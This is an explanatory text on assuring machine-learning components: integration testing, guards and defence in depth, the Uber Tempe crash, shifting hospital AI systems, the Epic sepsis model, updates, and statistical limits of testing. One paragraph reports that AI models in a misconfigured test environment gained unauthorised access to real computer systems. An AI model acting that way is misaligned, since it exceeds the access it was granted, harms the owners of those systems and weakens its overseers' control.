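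None of these requirements would be adequate alone. A missed pedestrian has no box, so the miss cannot violate the limit on box size. As worded, that limit also permits a box so small that it cuts off the pedestrian's legs. If only 7% of the test frames contain a person, a detector that never reports anyone is right in 93% of them and meets the accuracy requirement. An assessor would therefore want separate limits for missed pedestrians and false alarms.

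The distance that a five-pixel error represents also depends on the camera. At 50 metres, it is 25 centimetres if the focal length is equivalent to 1,000 pixels, and 50 centimetres if the focal length is half that. Hawkins and colleagues use 50 centimetres elsewhere in their guidance as an example of the largest acceptable error in a pedestrian's position, so the second camera would leave no margin. The people who label the training images need an equally exact rule for recording each pedestrian's position. The suggested rule is to mark the part of the body closest to the road, because a label in the middle of the body could miss a foot that is already on the road.

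Requirements can also flow upwards, from the model to the wider system. When the team analyses the finished model's outputs, it may find a kind of failure that nobody foresaw. It must then report it to the people responsible for the whole system, who may have to change the risk rating of a hazard. The team may also discover that it has assumed something about another part, for instance that the camera will always deliver a usable picture. It must record that assumption in the description of the system's environment or as an additional requirement.

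### Putting the component into the finished system

A model can meet all its requirements on a developer's computer and still fail when it runs in a car. The last stage of AMLAS is therefore to check whether the assumptions made during development still hold, whether the hardware can run the model quickly enough, and how the system responds to errors.

In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, the developers assume that a pedestrian detector will be used only in daylight, so the car monitors the light level and hands control back to a human driver when daylight fades. An assessor would have to examine the light sensor and the handover as well as the detector, because the claim that the detector is safe depends on them too.

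Timing is impossible to assess from the model alone. A large neural network may score well but need more computing power than a car has, in which case the developers have to train a smaller one and test it again. Receiving data over an external network can add further delay. At 30 mph, a car moves 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second. The team therefore has to measure the longest delay in each driving scenario, since an average could hide the few slow responses that matter.

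The team also predicts what kinds of wrong output the model will produce and records them, along with erroneous inputs, in an "erroneous behaviour log" so that it can design a response to each. One entry might concern a pedestrian who disappears for a few frames behind another object. The software can ignore a short gap in the detections because people do not vanish, but the same rule may also prolong a false detection and make the car brake when nobody is there.

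In another of the guidance's examples, a pedestrian detector has to reach 80% accuracy but cannot do so in every frame, so the system takes the majority result from a series of consecutive frames. If the detector found a pedestrian in each frame with a probability of 0.8, and its errors in different frames were independent, a majority vote over nine frames would find the pedestrian about 98% of the time. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses someone in a dark coat in the first frame will probably miss them in the next eight. In the worst case, voting is no more accurate than using a single frame. It also adds a delay. At 30 frames a second, nine frames last 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels four metres.

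The team then tests the integrated system in operational scenarios, such as changing lanes on a motorway or stopping at a red light. Simulation makes dangerous scenarios safe to test, but the team has to show that the simulator resembles the real environment closely enough. Many simulators model sensor noise poorly, including the reflections that interfere with lidar. One remedy is hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects the real hardware to a simulated environment. Another is a shadow deployment, in which the new system runs in real conditions while an established one remains in control. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest supervised trials. For six months, a hospital might use a system that diagnoses retinal disease while clinicians make every final decision.

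### Trusting the component or guarding it

To argue that a system with an ML component is safe, a developer can try to show that the component itself deserves trust, or can surround it with safeguards that keep the system safe when the component fails. Bloomfield and Rushby call these the trustworthiness and dependability perspectives. They treat the two as ends of a spectrum and place themselves near the dependability end.

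A developer who relies on trust in a component has to prove that it behaves acceptably throughout its operational design domain. The evidence includes precise requirements, training data that cover the known hazards, and extensive tests. Tests alone cannot provide enough evidence. Suppose the target for self-driving cars is one death per billion miles, roughly a tenth of the US rate. By a rule that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, a system that has run without failure for some period has, in the absence of other information, about an even chance of running that long again without failure. A fleet could therefore drive a billion miles without killing anyone and still have only about an even chance of doing so over the next billion.

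Makers of aircraft software meet stricter targets because they understand how the software works and have checked it in detail before the tests begin. With that prior confidence, a period without failures can support a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that developers can claim the same confidence in an ML component, whose inner workings nobody understands in comparable detail.

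The alternative is a guard, a separate component that checks the system's behaviour while it runs and intervenes when necessary. If engineers build the guard from conventional software, they can assure it by conventional means and need to prove little about the ML component. They must still prove that the guard detects every relevant hazard, that its information is reliable and that its intervention leaves the system in a safe state. The guard must also avoid frequent false alarms and introduce no hazards of its own.

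A guard on the ML component works well for a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, whatever the ML component outputs. Sometimes a designer can change the product to make a guard possible. For instance, a shuttle bus on its own track does not have to recognise cyclists and other traffic.

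A car on a public road is harder to guard. To judge whether a manoeuvre is safe, the guard needs the positions of other road users, which usually come from the same ML component. If the component has missed a pedestrian, the guard will approve a course that hits them. A guard that uses only simple radar and emergency braking avoids this dependence, but it is crude. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. Bloomfield and Rushby also report the counter-argument that a small set of simple guards might be enough, because in the last second before an accident a car can do little except brake or swerve, however the accident began. The developers would still have to show that the guards always choose the right response.

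Guards for decisions about people can have a similar problem. A hiring tool could repeat each assessment with the applicant's race or gender changed and compare the results. If they differ, a person can review the case. But if the application does not state the applicant's race, the guard may need its own ML component to infer it, and that component can be wrong too.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore favour defence in depth, meaning several different layers of protection. Nuclear power stations usually have three layers. An operating system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if both have failed. Only the shutdown system has to meet the highest standard of proof. The other two make shutdowns rare, which matters because shutdowns are disruptive and expensive.

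In a car, the equivalent might be a main driving system, a second ML system used only for safety, and a conventional emergency brake. Suppose the main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake, which cannot distinguish a box from a boulder, would stop the car abruptly. The second system might have treated the object as an unknown obstruction much earlier and changed lanes.

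Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the layers' failure rates, because some situations are difficult for any system. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and do so independently, they fail together once in 100 million demands. But if one demand in 100,000 is so unusual that both systems fail, they fail together about once in 100,000 demands, which is a thousand times as often, even though each can still have an overall failure rate of one in 10,000.

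No feasible amount of testing can show that two such systems fail independently, because joint failures are too rare to count. An assessor can, however, look for common causes of failure. Two detectors may use the same camera or training images, or a guard may use the same list of objects as the system it checks. Removing a shared cause makes the layers safer, but finding none does not show that they fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the final layer to be strong enough to support the safety claim on its own.

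### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and its radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact.

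| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then by turns unknown object and vehicle | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
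| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The ML component misclassified the pedestrian throughout, but the errors were so harmful because of a rule in the surrounding software. Each time the classification changed, the system ignored the positions it had already recorded for her and predicted her path afresh. It therefore never detected that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the label changes, which lets a tracker follow someone across the road even if the classifier cannot identify them.

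Uber had added the one-second braking delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second the car travelled about 19 metres. The operator, whom Uber expected to deal with emergencies, received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. It was not designed to brake hard merely to reduce the impact speed, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

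The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency brake, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With the emergency brake active, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results probably overstate the brake's performance, because they come from the manufacturer and assume perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walks in a straight line at constant speed. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

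That left the operator as the main safeguard. She had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had placed her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and insufficient state oversight of testing.

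The operator's failures were connected to the machine's performance, because people tend to become complacent and watch a system less closely the longer it drives without incident. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. A developer therefore cannot count the system and its operator as independent safeguards.

Developers of general-purpose AI have made comparable mistakes with the environments used to test their models. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a misconfigured environment at an outside tester left internet access open, and that its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The company attributes the incidents partly to the models' own behaviour, and acknowledges that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

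### A hospital with four connected systems

In Tempe, a single company controlled the driving system and could decide which of the car's safeguards stayed on. Responsibility is harder to locate when a customer connects products from several suppliers. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, contains a hypothetical case of this kind. A hospital uses four AI systems for surgical patients, each from a different supplier and each acceptable when assessed alone:

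- System A estimates each patient's risk of death within 30 days and of major complications before surgery.
- System B recommends doses of anaesthetic during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom A has rated as high-risk.
- System C monitors vital signs on the ward and warns staff when a patient deteriorates. It sets tight alarm limits for A's high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, so that nurses do not hear too many false alarms.
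- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimate of how likely each patient is to deteriorate.

The supplier of A then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients. On its own, this update probably needs no new legal assessment, and it makes A more accurate for elderly people. But a given risk score now corresponds to a different group of patients than it did when C's supplier validated the alarm limits. C may therefore perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

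CERRE gives no patient numbers, so these are invented. Suppose the update to A moves 80 patients from the high-risk class to the low-risk class, C gives them looser alarm limits, and eight of them deteriorate after surgery. Under the tight limits, C would detect 90% of such cases in time, so the expected number of misses would be 8 × 0.10, or 0.8. Under the looser limits it detects 70%, so the update triples the expected number of missed deteriorations in this group to 8 × 0.30, or 2.4.

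This can happen even if A's new scores are correct. An elderly patient's chance of dying within 30 days may be lower than the old model estimated. But C uses the risk class to decide how large a change in pulse or blood pressure should bring a nurse to the bedside, and a patient who is likely to survive the month may still need close observation on the first night.

The effects extend beyond C. B may be less cautious with the same 80 patients during surgery. If C underestimates their chance of deteriorating, D may recommend moving them out of intensive care too early. Looser limits also produce fewer false alarms, so nurses may respond faster to the remaining ones. The hospital would have to measure the net effect.

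The hospital may also be the only party able to check how the update to A affects C. A's supplier can report that its model has improved and C's supplier that its product is unchanged, but neither report shows how the two work together. Before accepting the update, the hospital could replay recorded vital signs through C with the old risk classes and again with the new ones, then compare the alarms with what happened to the patients. A simpler check is to count the patients in each class. If 300 out of 1,000 were high-risk before the update and 220 are afterwards, someone should ask C's supplier whether the alarm limits still suit the patients they apply to.

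## How a deployed system changes, and what assessors ask about it

In the hospital example, the supplier of system A made a deliberate update and could have told its customers about it. Other changes are unannounced, and some happen even though nobody has modified the software. Assessors therefore ask about adaptability, the capacity of a deployed system to change, or be changed by people, as data and conditions change. A developer can test a new version before releasing it, but has no new release to test when only the data or conditions change.

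### Five kinds of change

In another of CERRE's hypothetical cases, a retailer buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The examples of retraining, changed parts and new use in this table come from that case. The other two examples are invented.

| Kind of change | Example in the hiring tool | Who makes it | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world shifts while the model stays fixed | A recession brings in applicants with far more experience | Nobody connected with the system | Possibly nobody, until the new staff perform badly or leave |
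| Someone retrains the model and releases a new version | Retraining on the latest 12 months of applications | The developer, or a customer with the right tools | The team that retrains it, but not the applicants |
| The model learns online | The ranking adjusts after each decision by a recruiter | The system, following a procedure the developer designed | Possibly nobody, because no release marks the change |
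| Parts around the model change | The personnel department lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, or the vendor replaces the underlying language model | The customer or a supplier | Whoever makes the change, but perhaps nobody else |
| People put the system to a new use | The personnel department ranks current employees for promotion | Users or their managers | The users, who may not think of it as a change to the system |

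Several changes can happen together. In CERRE's case, the retailer starts using the tool for promotions, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. An assessor who treats all this as one update may check the video feature and overlook the new data.

### A fixed model in a changing world

Let x stand for an input, such as a patient's temperature and pulse, and y for the outcome that the model should predict, such as whether the patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of input and outcome. Distribution shift is a difference between this distribution in the development data and in use:

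P_dev(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

The joint distribution equals P(x) · P(y|x), the probability of an input times the probability of the outcome given that input. It also equals P(y) · P(x|y). Statisticians use these two forms to distinguish three kinds of shift:

- In covariate shift, the inputs P(x) change, but the relation P(y|x) stays the same.
- In label shift, the frequency of the outcome P(y) changes, but each outcome still produces the same mix of inputs, P(x|y).
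- In concept shift, the relation P(y|x) itself changes, so the same input now points to a different outcome.

The categories overlap. For instance, if sepsis becomes rarer, a patient with a given temperature is less likely to have it, so label shift usually changes P(y|x) as well.

In an invented example, a sepsis alert sounds whenever a patient has a fever. Of 1,000 patients in the development data, 200 have a fever, and 60 of those (30%) have sepsis. Of the 800 without a fever, 40 (5%) have sepsis. The table shows what happens to the alert for another 1,000 patients if one thing changes.

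| Situation | Alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct | Sepsis cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | 200 | 60 | 30% | 40 |
| Covariate shift: twice as many patients have a fever | 400 | 120 | 30% | 30 |
| Label shift: sepsis is half as common | 178 | 30 | 17% | 20 |
| Concept shift: a virus causes most fevers, and only 10% of feverish patients have sepsis | 200 | 20 | 10% | 40 |

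Under covariate shift, each alert is as reliable as before, but nurses have to respond to twice as many. Under concept shift, alerts are wrong nine times out of ten, even though the numbers of fevers and alerts have not changed. To detect this change, the hospital would have to compare the alerts with later diagnoses, because it does not show in the model's inputs or outputs.

Definitions of distribution shift vary on this point. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of methods for producing safety evidence, applies the term only to inputs. Under that definition, the last row of the table would not count as distribution shift. An assessor who reads that a developer "monitors for distribution shift" should therefore ask which distribution the developer measures.

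Ashmore and colleagues list four reasons why inputs in use may differ from those in development. The development data may never have represented the place where the system is used, or the system may have since spread to other places. A sensor or another part that feeds the model may have failed. An attacker may have manipulated the inputs. Finally, the process that generates the data may have changed, which they consider especially harmful when people are reacting to the model itself. For example, if applicants learn which phrases the hiring tool rewards, they will add them to their CVs, and those phrases will no longer distinguish good candidates from others.

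Most methods in the survey need many inputs from actual use to detect a shift, so a system may run for some time under untested conditions. The Coalition for Health AI therefore includes questions about drift, meaning gradual shift, in the last checkpoint of its checklist. The team has to define "significant" drift and justify the threshold, which should be low enough to give warning before many patients are harmed. It also needs criteria for subgroups, because a change that harms one group may not show in the average.

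### The Epic sepsis alert

Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital records software, offered its customers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. The company developed it on 2013–2015 records from three health systems. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

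The Michigan team calculated the probability that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the team found 0.63. At the threshold the hospital used, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and only about one in eight of those alerts was correct. It caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis and missed the other 1,709.

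These results show that a customer could not rely on the developer's figures for its own hospital, but not that the model had got worse over time. Michigan's patients and routines differed from those in the development data, and the researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the model might have scored just as badly there in 2015.

The pandemic then changed the conditions within a few weeks. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alert off in April 2020 because it was producing spurious warnings. They attribute the spurious warnings to changes in the patient population and note that COVID-19 had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift in the terms above.

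Covariate shift probably contributed too. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that alerts from the same model rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Hospitals had postponed planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Some of the additional alerts may have been justified, but the count doesn't show how many.

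*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that the Epic sepsis model did little better than chance once predictions made after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis were excluded. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from data that reflected clinicians' own decisions, such as the tests they ordered. Such a model is vulnerable to changes in staff behaviour as well as changes in disease. For example, if doctors begin to wait for the alert before ordering a test, the model loses information it needs to produce the alert.

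In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues tested three ways of detecting shift in medical images, including chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 arrived. They concluded that a model's measured performance is a poor guide to whether its inputs have changed. A hospital that tracks only accuracy may therefore miss a shift that has not yet caused errors, and one that tracks only inputs would miss the concept shift in the fever example.

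### New releases and online learning

Retraining is the usual remedy for a shift, but it also changes the system. CERRE notes that when the retailer retrains its tool on recent applications, performance may move slightly between demographic groups. In an invented example, the tool judges 80% of 1,000 applicants correctly before retraining. Afterwards, it correctly judges 82% of the 900 majority-group applicants and 70% of the 100 minority-group applicants. Overall accuracy has risen to 80.8%, so a release note could truthfully report an improvement.

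Assessment results for one version of a system do not automatically apply to the next, so standards for road vehicles require checks before release. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) summarises ISO/PAS 8800 as requiring the manufacturer to monitor the AI system in operation, prepare a response to unacceptable risks, and obtain a new approval for any modified system before it returns to use. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies the same standard to a model that estimates a battery's charge, the safety requirements may also need to change.

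A related specification, ISO/TS 5083:2025, covers automated driving systems that perform the whole driving task under certain conditions. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which draws on it, a manufacturer making a field update first assesses the update's effect on safety, performance and compliance. The manufacturer then verifies the system against its requirements again, and validates again that the system is suitable for its use. Some test scenarios come from what the manufacturer has observed since deployment.

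A sound new version can still cause harm during installation. Ashmore and colleagues describe three ways to manage the switch:

- The system waits in a safe state. For a self-driving car, that could mean standing still with the parking brake on, the doors locked and nobody inside, perhaps only on the owner's driveway or at a service centre.
- The system has two identical channels. One stays live while engineers update the other, and then the two swap roles.
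- The software allows engineers to replace code while it runs, as programs in the language Erlang can.

Using two channels avoids an interruption because one stays live while the other is updated, but the system has no identical backup during the update. An assessor should ask what happens if the live channel fails during that time. Ashmore and colleagues also borrow questions from aviation, where engineers load new software into aircraft in service. The questions are whether the system detects a corrupted or incomplete file, whether the new software is compatible with everything else on board, and whether someone could start the loading by accident or tamper with the update.

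A manufacturer with many vehicles can release an update gradually and measure its effects. This limits the damage from a bad update, but it exposes some road users to the new version before others, which Ashmore and colleagues mention as an ethical problem. Small releases also reveal rare faults slowly. If 500 cars receive an update and each drives 30 miles a day, they cover 15,000 miles a day, so a fault that occurs once per million miles would take about 67 days to appear on average.

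With online learning, the model continues to learn in use, and the developer doesn't release each new version separately. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a system's behaviour can then change without its developers' involvement. Machines that leave the factory with the same model could soon each be running a different one. A requirement to approve each version before release is hard to apply, so the developer has to specify in advance what the system may learn. A good specification would state which parameters can change, how far they can move, and which tests a changed model must pass before it controls anything.

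Online learning also requires more detailed records. To explain an accident that involves a fixed model, investigators can run the recorded inputs through the same version again. If the model has been learning, they also need its internal state at the time. Ashmore and colleagues therefore recommend recording that state whenever it can change, but do not specify how often to record it or how long to keep the data.

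Their survey found many techniques for integrating and monitoring a model but only two for updating one: managing the update process and controlling how much the machines in a fleet differ. They suggest that few manufacturers, if any, had large numbers of autonomous systems in use at the time, so there was little need for update techniques.

### Changes around the model

A product can behave differently even though its model has not changed. In CERRE's case, the retailer's personnel department uses settings provided by the vendor to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The tool now selects different people, although nobody has edited any code or added any data. The manager who moved the cut-off may see this as an administrative decision and tell neither the vendor nor the assessor.

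Products built on large language models have more parts that can change. The base model is a general-purpose model, often owned by another company. The prompt contains the product's standing instructions, tools let the model search databases or send messages, and filters block certain inputs or outputs. A change to any of these can alter the product's answers.

CERRE describes a company that builds a recruiting product on a supplier's model. The product sends the model a prompt containing a job description and a batch of CVs, and receives a ranked shortlist with reasons. Suppose the supplier replaces the model but keeps its name and web interface the same. The same CVs may then produce a different shortlist, even though the company's code, prompt and version number are unchanged and its change log has no new entry. The employers who use the product are a step further from the supplier and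 even less likely to find out about the replacement.

Writing about vehicles in 2020, Bloomfield and colleagues warned of supplier updates "with effects unknown to the developers". Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured such effects for language models in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version added formatting marks around its code. A human reader would ignore the marks, but a product that executed the answer directly would stop working, even if the code was as good as before.

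One item on the health checklist is whether the team documents all updates, with the version changes and the results of impact tests. The owner of the recruiting product could answer yes in good faith, because it has documented every update it knows about. An assessor should therefore ask how the owner would learn of a change by the supplier. Good evidence would include a contract that guarantees notice of changes, a fixed model version if the supplier offers one, and a log of which version produced each answer. If the supplier eventually withdraws the fixed version, using it will only have postponed the problem.

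Ashmore and colleagues suggest a minimum equipment list, which states what must be present and working for the model to be safe to use. They note that the list can also protect the model against changes elsewhere in the system. For the recruiting product, a similar list could record the assessed baseline, including the base model, prompt, tools, thresholds and filters.

### New uses for an old system

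The retailer's hiring tool was meant to find people who would do well in an entry-level job. When the retailer uses it for promotions, it wants to know who would make a good supervisor, and the tool's accuracy on the first question is weak evidence of its accuracy on the second. CERRE also considers a milder variant, in which the retailer adds no data or features but applies the tool to every job it advertises. The software is then the same as what the vendor delivered, so a technical comparison of versions would show no difference.

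A new use can also develop gradually. In another of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. The personnel staff use it to summarise CVs, and some then ask it to compare candidates systematically, although no manager has decided to introduce a hiring tool. The supplier can also widen the range of uses by adding features that let the assistant plan and act by itself, so that it contributes to decisions that nobody deliberately deployed it for.

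The health checklist has several questions that can reveal such changes. One is whether staff have a way to report unintended uses and whether there are periodic audits for "off-label" use, doctors' term for prescribing a drug for an unapproved purpose. Others are whether users ignore the system, work around it, or respond to its output in ways the team did not expect. These questions need evidence from observation and interviews, because a log may show that a nurse opened a risk score but rarely shows what she used it for.

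### The adaptability questions

Ashmore and colleagues list three properties that a deployed model should have. It should suit its purpose, the wider system should be able to tolerate its occasional errors, and it should be "adaptable", meaning easy for people to change. Being easy to change is not enough to make a model safe, since one that anyone could replace in seconds would be dangerous.

In their outline of a safety case, Bloomfield and colleagues include claims that the organisation detects when a change is necessary, that the agreed change is adequate, and that engineers have implemented it. These claims follow IEC 62853, an international standard for systems whose parts and surroundings keep changing. Bloomfield and colleagues want the people affected to have reason, before deployment, to be confident in how the system will adapt afterwards.

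| Question | Source | Evidence an assessor would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds out that a change is necessary? | Bloomfield and colleagues; Coalition for Health AI | A named person or team; justified thresholds for drift; a route for complaints from users and patients |
| Who may trigger a change? | Coalition for Health AI; Ashmore and colleagues | Access controls; protection against accidental loading and tampering |
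| Within what limits? | Ashmore and colleagues; Bloomfield and colleagues | The conditions in which the system accepts an update; an argument that the agreed change is adequate |
| What must happen before the changed system returns to use? | ISO/PAS 8800, as summarised in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* | A new approval of the modified system |
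| What record remains? | Coalition for Health AI; Ashmore and colleagues | Version changes with the results of impact tests; recorded inputs, and the model's internal state if it can change |
| Has the use changed? | Coalition for Health AI | Reports and audits of off-label use; a comparison of performance between sites |
| How does the organisation reverse a change or retire the system? | Coalition for Health AI | A process for deciding whether to refine or discontinue the system; a plan for moving users to an alternative |

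A good answer might be that the retailer's personnel manager can set the cut-off anywhere between 60 and 75 points but needs the vendor's agreement for any other value. The record would show who changed the cut-off, when and why, and how the make-up of the shortlist changed. The vendor would need evidence that the tool performs acceptably at every cut-off the manager can choose without asking.

An attacker who controls a manufacturer's update service could alter every vehicle at once, so Bloomfield and colleagues include attacks on update infrastructure in the safety case. They also advise teams to review the security-informed hazard analysis periodically, and whenever someone updates a safety-related component or learns of a new threat.

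Returning to an earlier version of a system receives the least attention. The 60 items in the health checklist's last checkpoint cover correcting, discontinuing and retiring a system, but not reverting it. Discontinuing a system may be enough if people can manage without it, as Michigan's clinicians did when the hospital switched off the sepsis alert. It is a poor option for a service that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

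To return to an earlier version, an organisation needs a stored copy of the model and the thresholds, prompts and data formats that went with it. If the system learns online, the organisation also needs saved states from before the problem began. An organisation that uses a hosted product may be unable to go back if the supplier has withdrawn the old model.

Other systems may also have adapted to the new version. Suppose the hospital with four connected systems discovers a fault in the update to A and restores the old model. If C's supplier has already adjusted its alarm limits to suit A's new risk classes, those limits will not suit the old classes. The hospital would have to reverse both changes together, and it can do that only if it has recorded which versions of A and C worked with each other.

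## Why a change weakens earlier evidence

When a manufacturer updates a car's stop-sign detector, it already has test results for the old version. To use them in support of the new one, it needs an argument with four steps:

1. The tests show how version 1 performed under certain conditions.
2. The update replaces version 1 with version 2, or the conditions change.
3. Version 2, in its present conditions, is like version 1 in every respect that matters to the claim.
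4. The old results therefore support the same claim about version 2.

The conclusion follows only with the premise of similarity in step 3, which safety cases can easily leave unstated. The similarities that matter depend on the claim. For example, a new windscreen is irrelevant to a claim about the brakes but may matter a great deal to a claim about a camera mounted behind the windscreen.

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly holds that a vehicle's test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version in use when they were driven, and that every version needs some road testing of its own.

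Salako and colleagues consider the rule in IEC 61508 too strict. They argue that after a small change the old record is still relevant, but a little less so, and that it is hard to say how much less. They accept that a small change can make a system far less reliable, but say this is rare. Their argument is about systems in general, and it is hard to apply to a retrained model.

### Edited code and retrained models

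Suppose an engineer corrects the rule that releases a car's parking brake. Colleagues can compare the old and new files, see that three lines differ, and trace which other functions use the result. Designers of critical systems make this easier by partitioning, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as separating the critical parts from the rest and protecting them. If the steering code cannot read anything that the changed lines write, the team has reason to believe that its steering tests still apply. A reviewer can check each step of this reasoning, which may be wrong.

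A comparison of two versions of a neural network shows millions of changed numbers. Each number affects the output for a great many inputs, so nobody can tell from the list which images the new version will treat differently. The training procedure does not preserve old behaviour either. It usually looks for parameters w that minimise the average loss over N examples:

(1/N) · Σ loss(h_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

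This average can fall even if the model gets worse on some images, as long as it improves enough on others. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that the objective does not constrain the model's behavior on specific samples or in specific regions of the input space. Retraining a detector to cope with fog can therefore change its output for a sign in sunshine.

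*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compares two copies of an image classifier, ResNet-152, trained on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random numbers from which training began. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images.

The two copies had almost the same average accuracy but gave different answers for about one image in ten. This suggests that the similarity premise is fairly safe for claims about average accuracy on the same kind of data, if the developer has kept the training method and data the same. The premise is much weaker for claims about a particular road sign or a small group of patients, and safety claims are often of this kind.

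### How much a clean record proves

Many safety claims depend on a series of tests without a failure. Suppose every trial has the same unknown probability p of failing, and the trials are independent. The probability that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, statisticians set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n trials without a failure would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. This does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n. Calculating that probability requires some belief about the rate before the test.

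A team that has run 3,000 trials without a failure can therefore support a failure rate of at most 0.1%. Suppose it then retrains the model and runs 200 trials on the new version, again without a failure. If nothing carries over from the old version, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5%, which is fifteen times weaker. If the two versions were alike in every relevant respect, the team could count all 3,200 trials and claim a bound of just under 0.1%. The difference between these bounds depends entirely on whether the team can assume the versions are alike. The weaker bound is not evidence that the new version is worse, since its true failure rate may be as low as one in a million and 200 trials would be too few to show it.

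The trials must also resemble real use, and repeating nearly the same test 200 times does not provide 200 independent trials. One failure in 200 independent trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 2.4%.

For rare accidents, the testing required becomes impractically long. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is at least as safe, a company needs about 275 million miles without a death. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) takes that figure from a RAND Corporation study, and it agrees with the 3/n rule. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a month would need more than two years to cover that distance. If the company releases a new version every month and no evidence carries over, each version has at most 10 million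 miles of evidence. The best upper bound the company could then support for a version's fatality rate would be about 27 times the human rate.

### Letting part of the old record count

Bayesian statistics can give the old record some weight. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test, then updates it with the results. Few assessors can justify a complete prior. If they fill the gaps with a mathematically convenient formula, the result may be more optimistic than the evidence supports. When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on that formula.

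Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic result.

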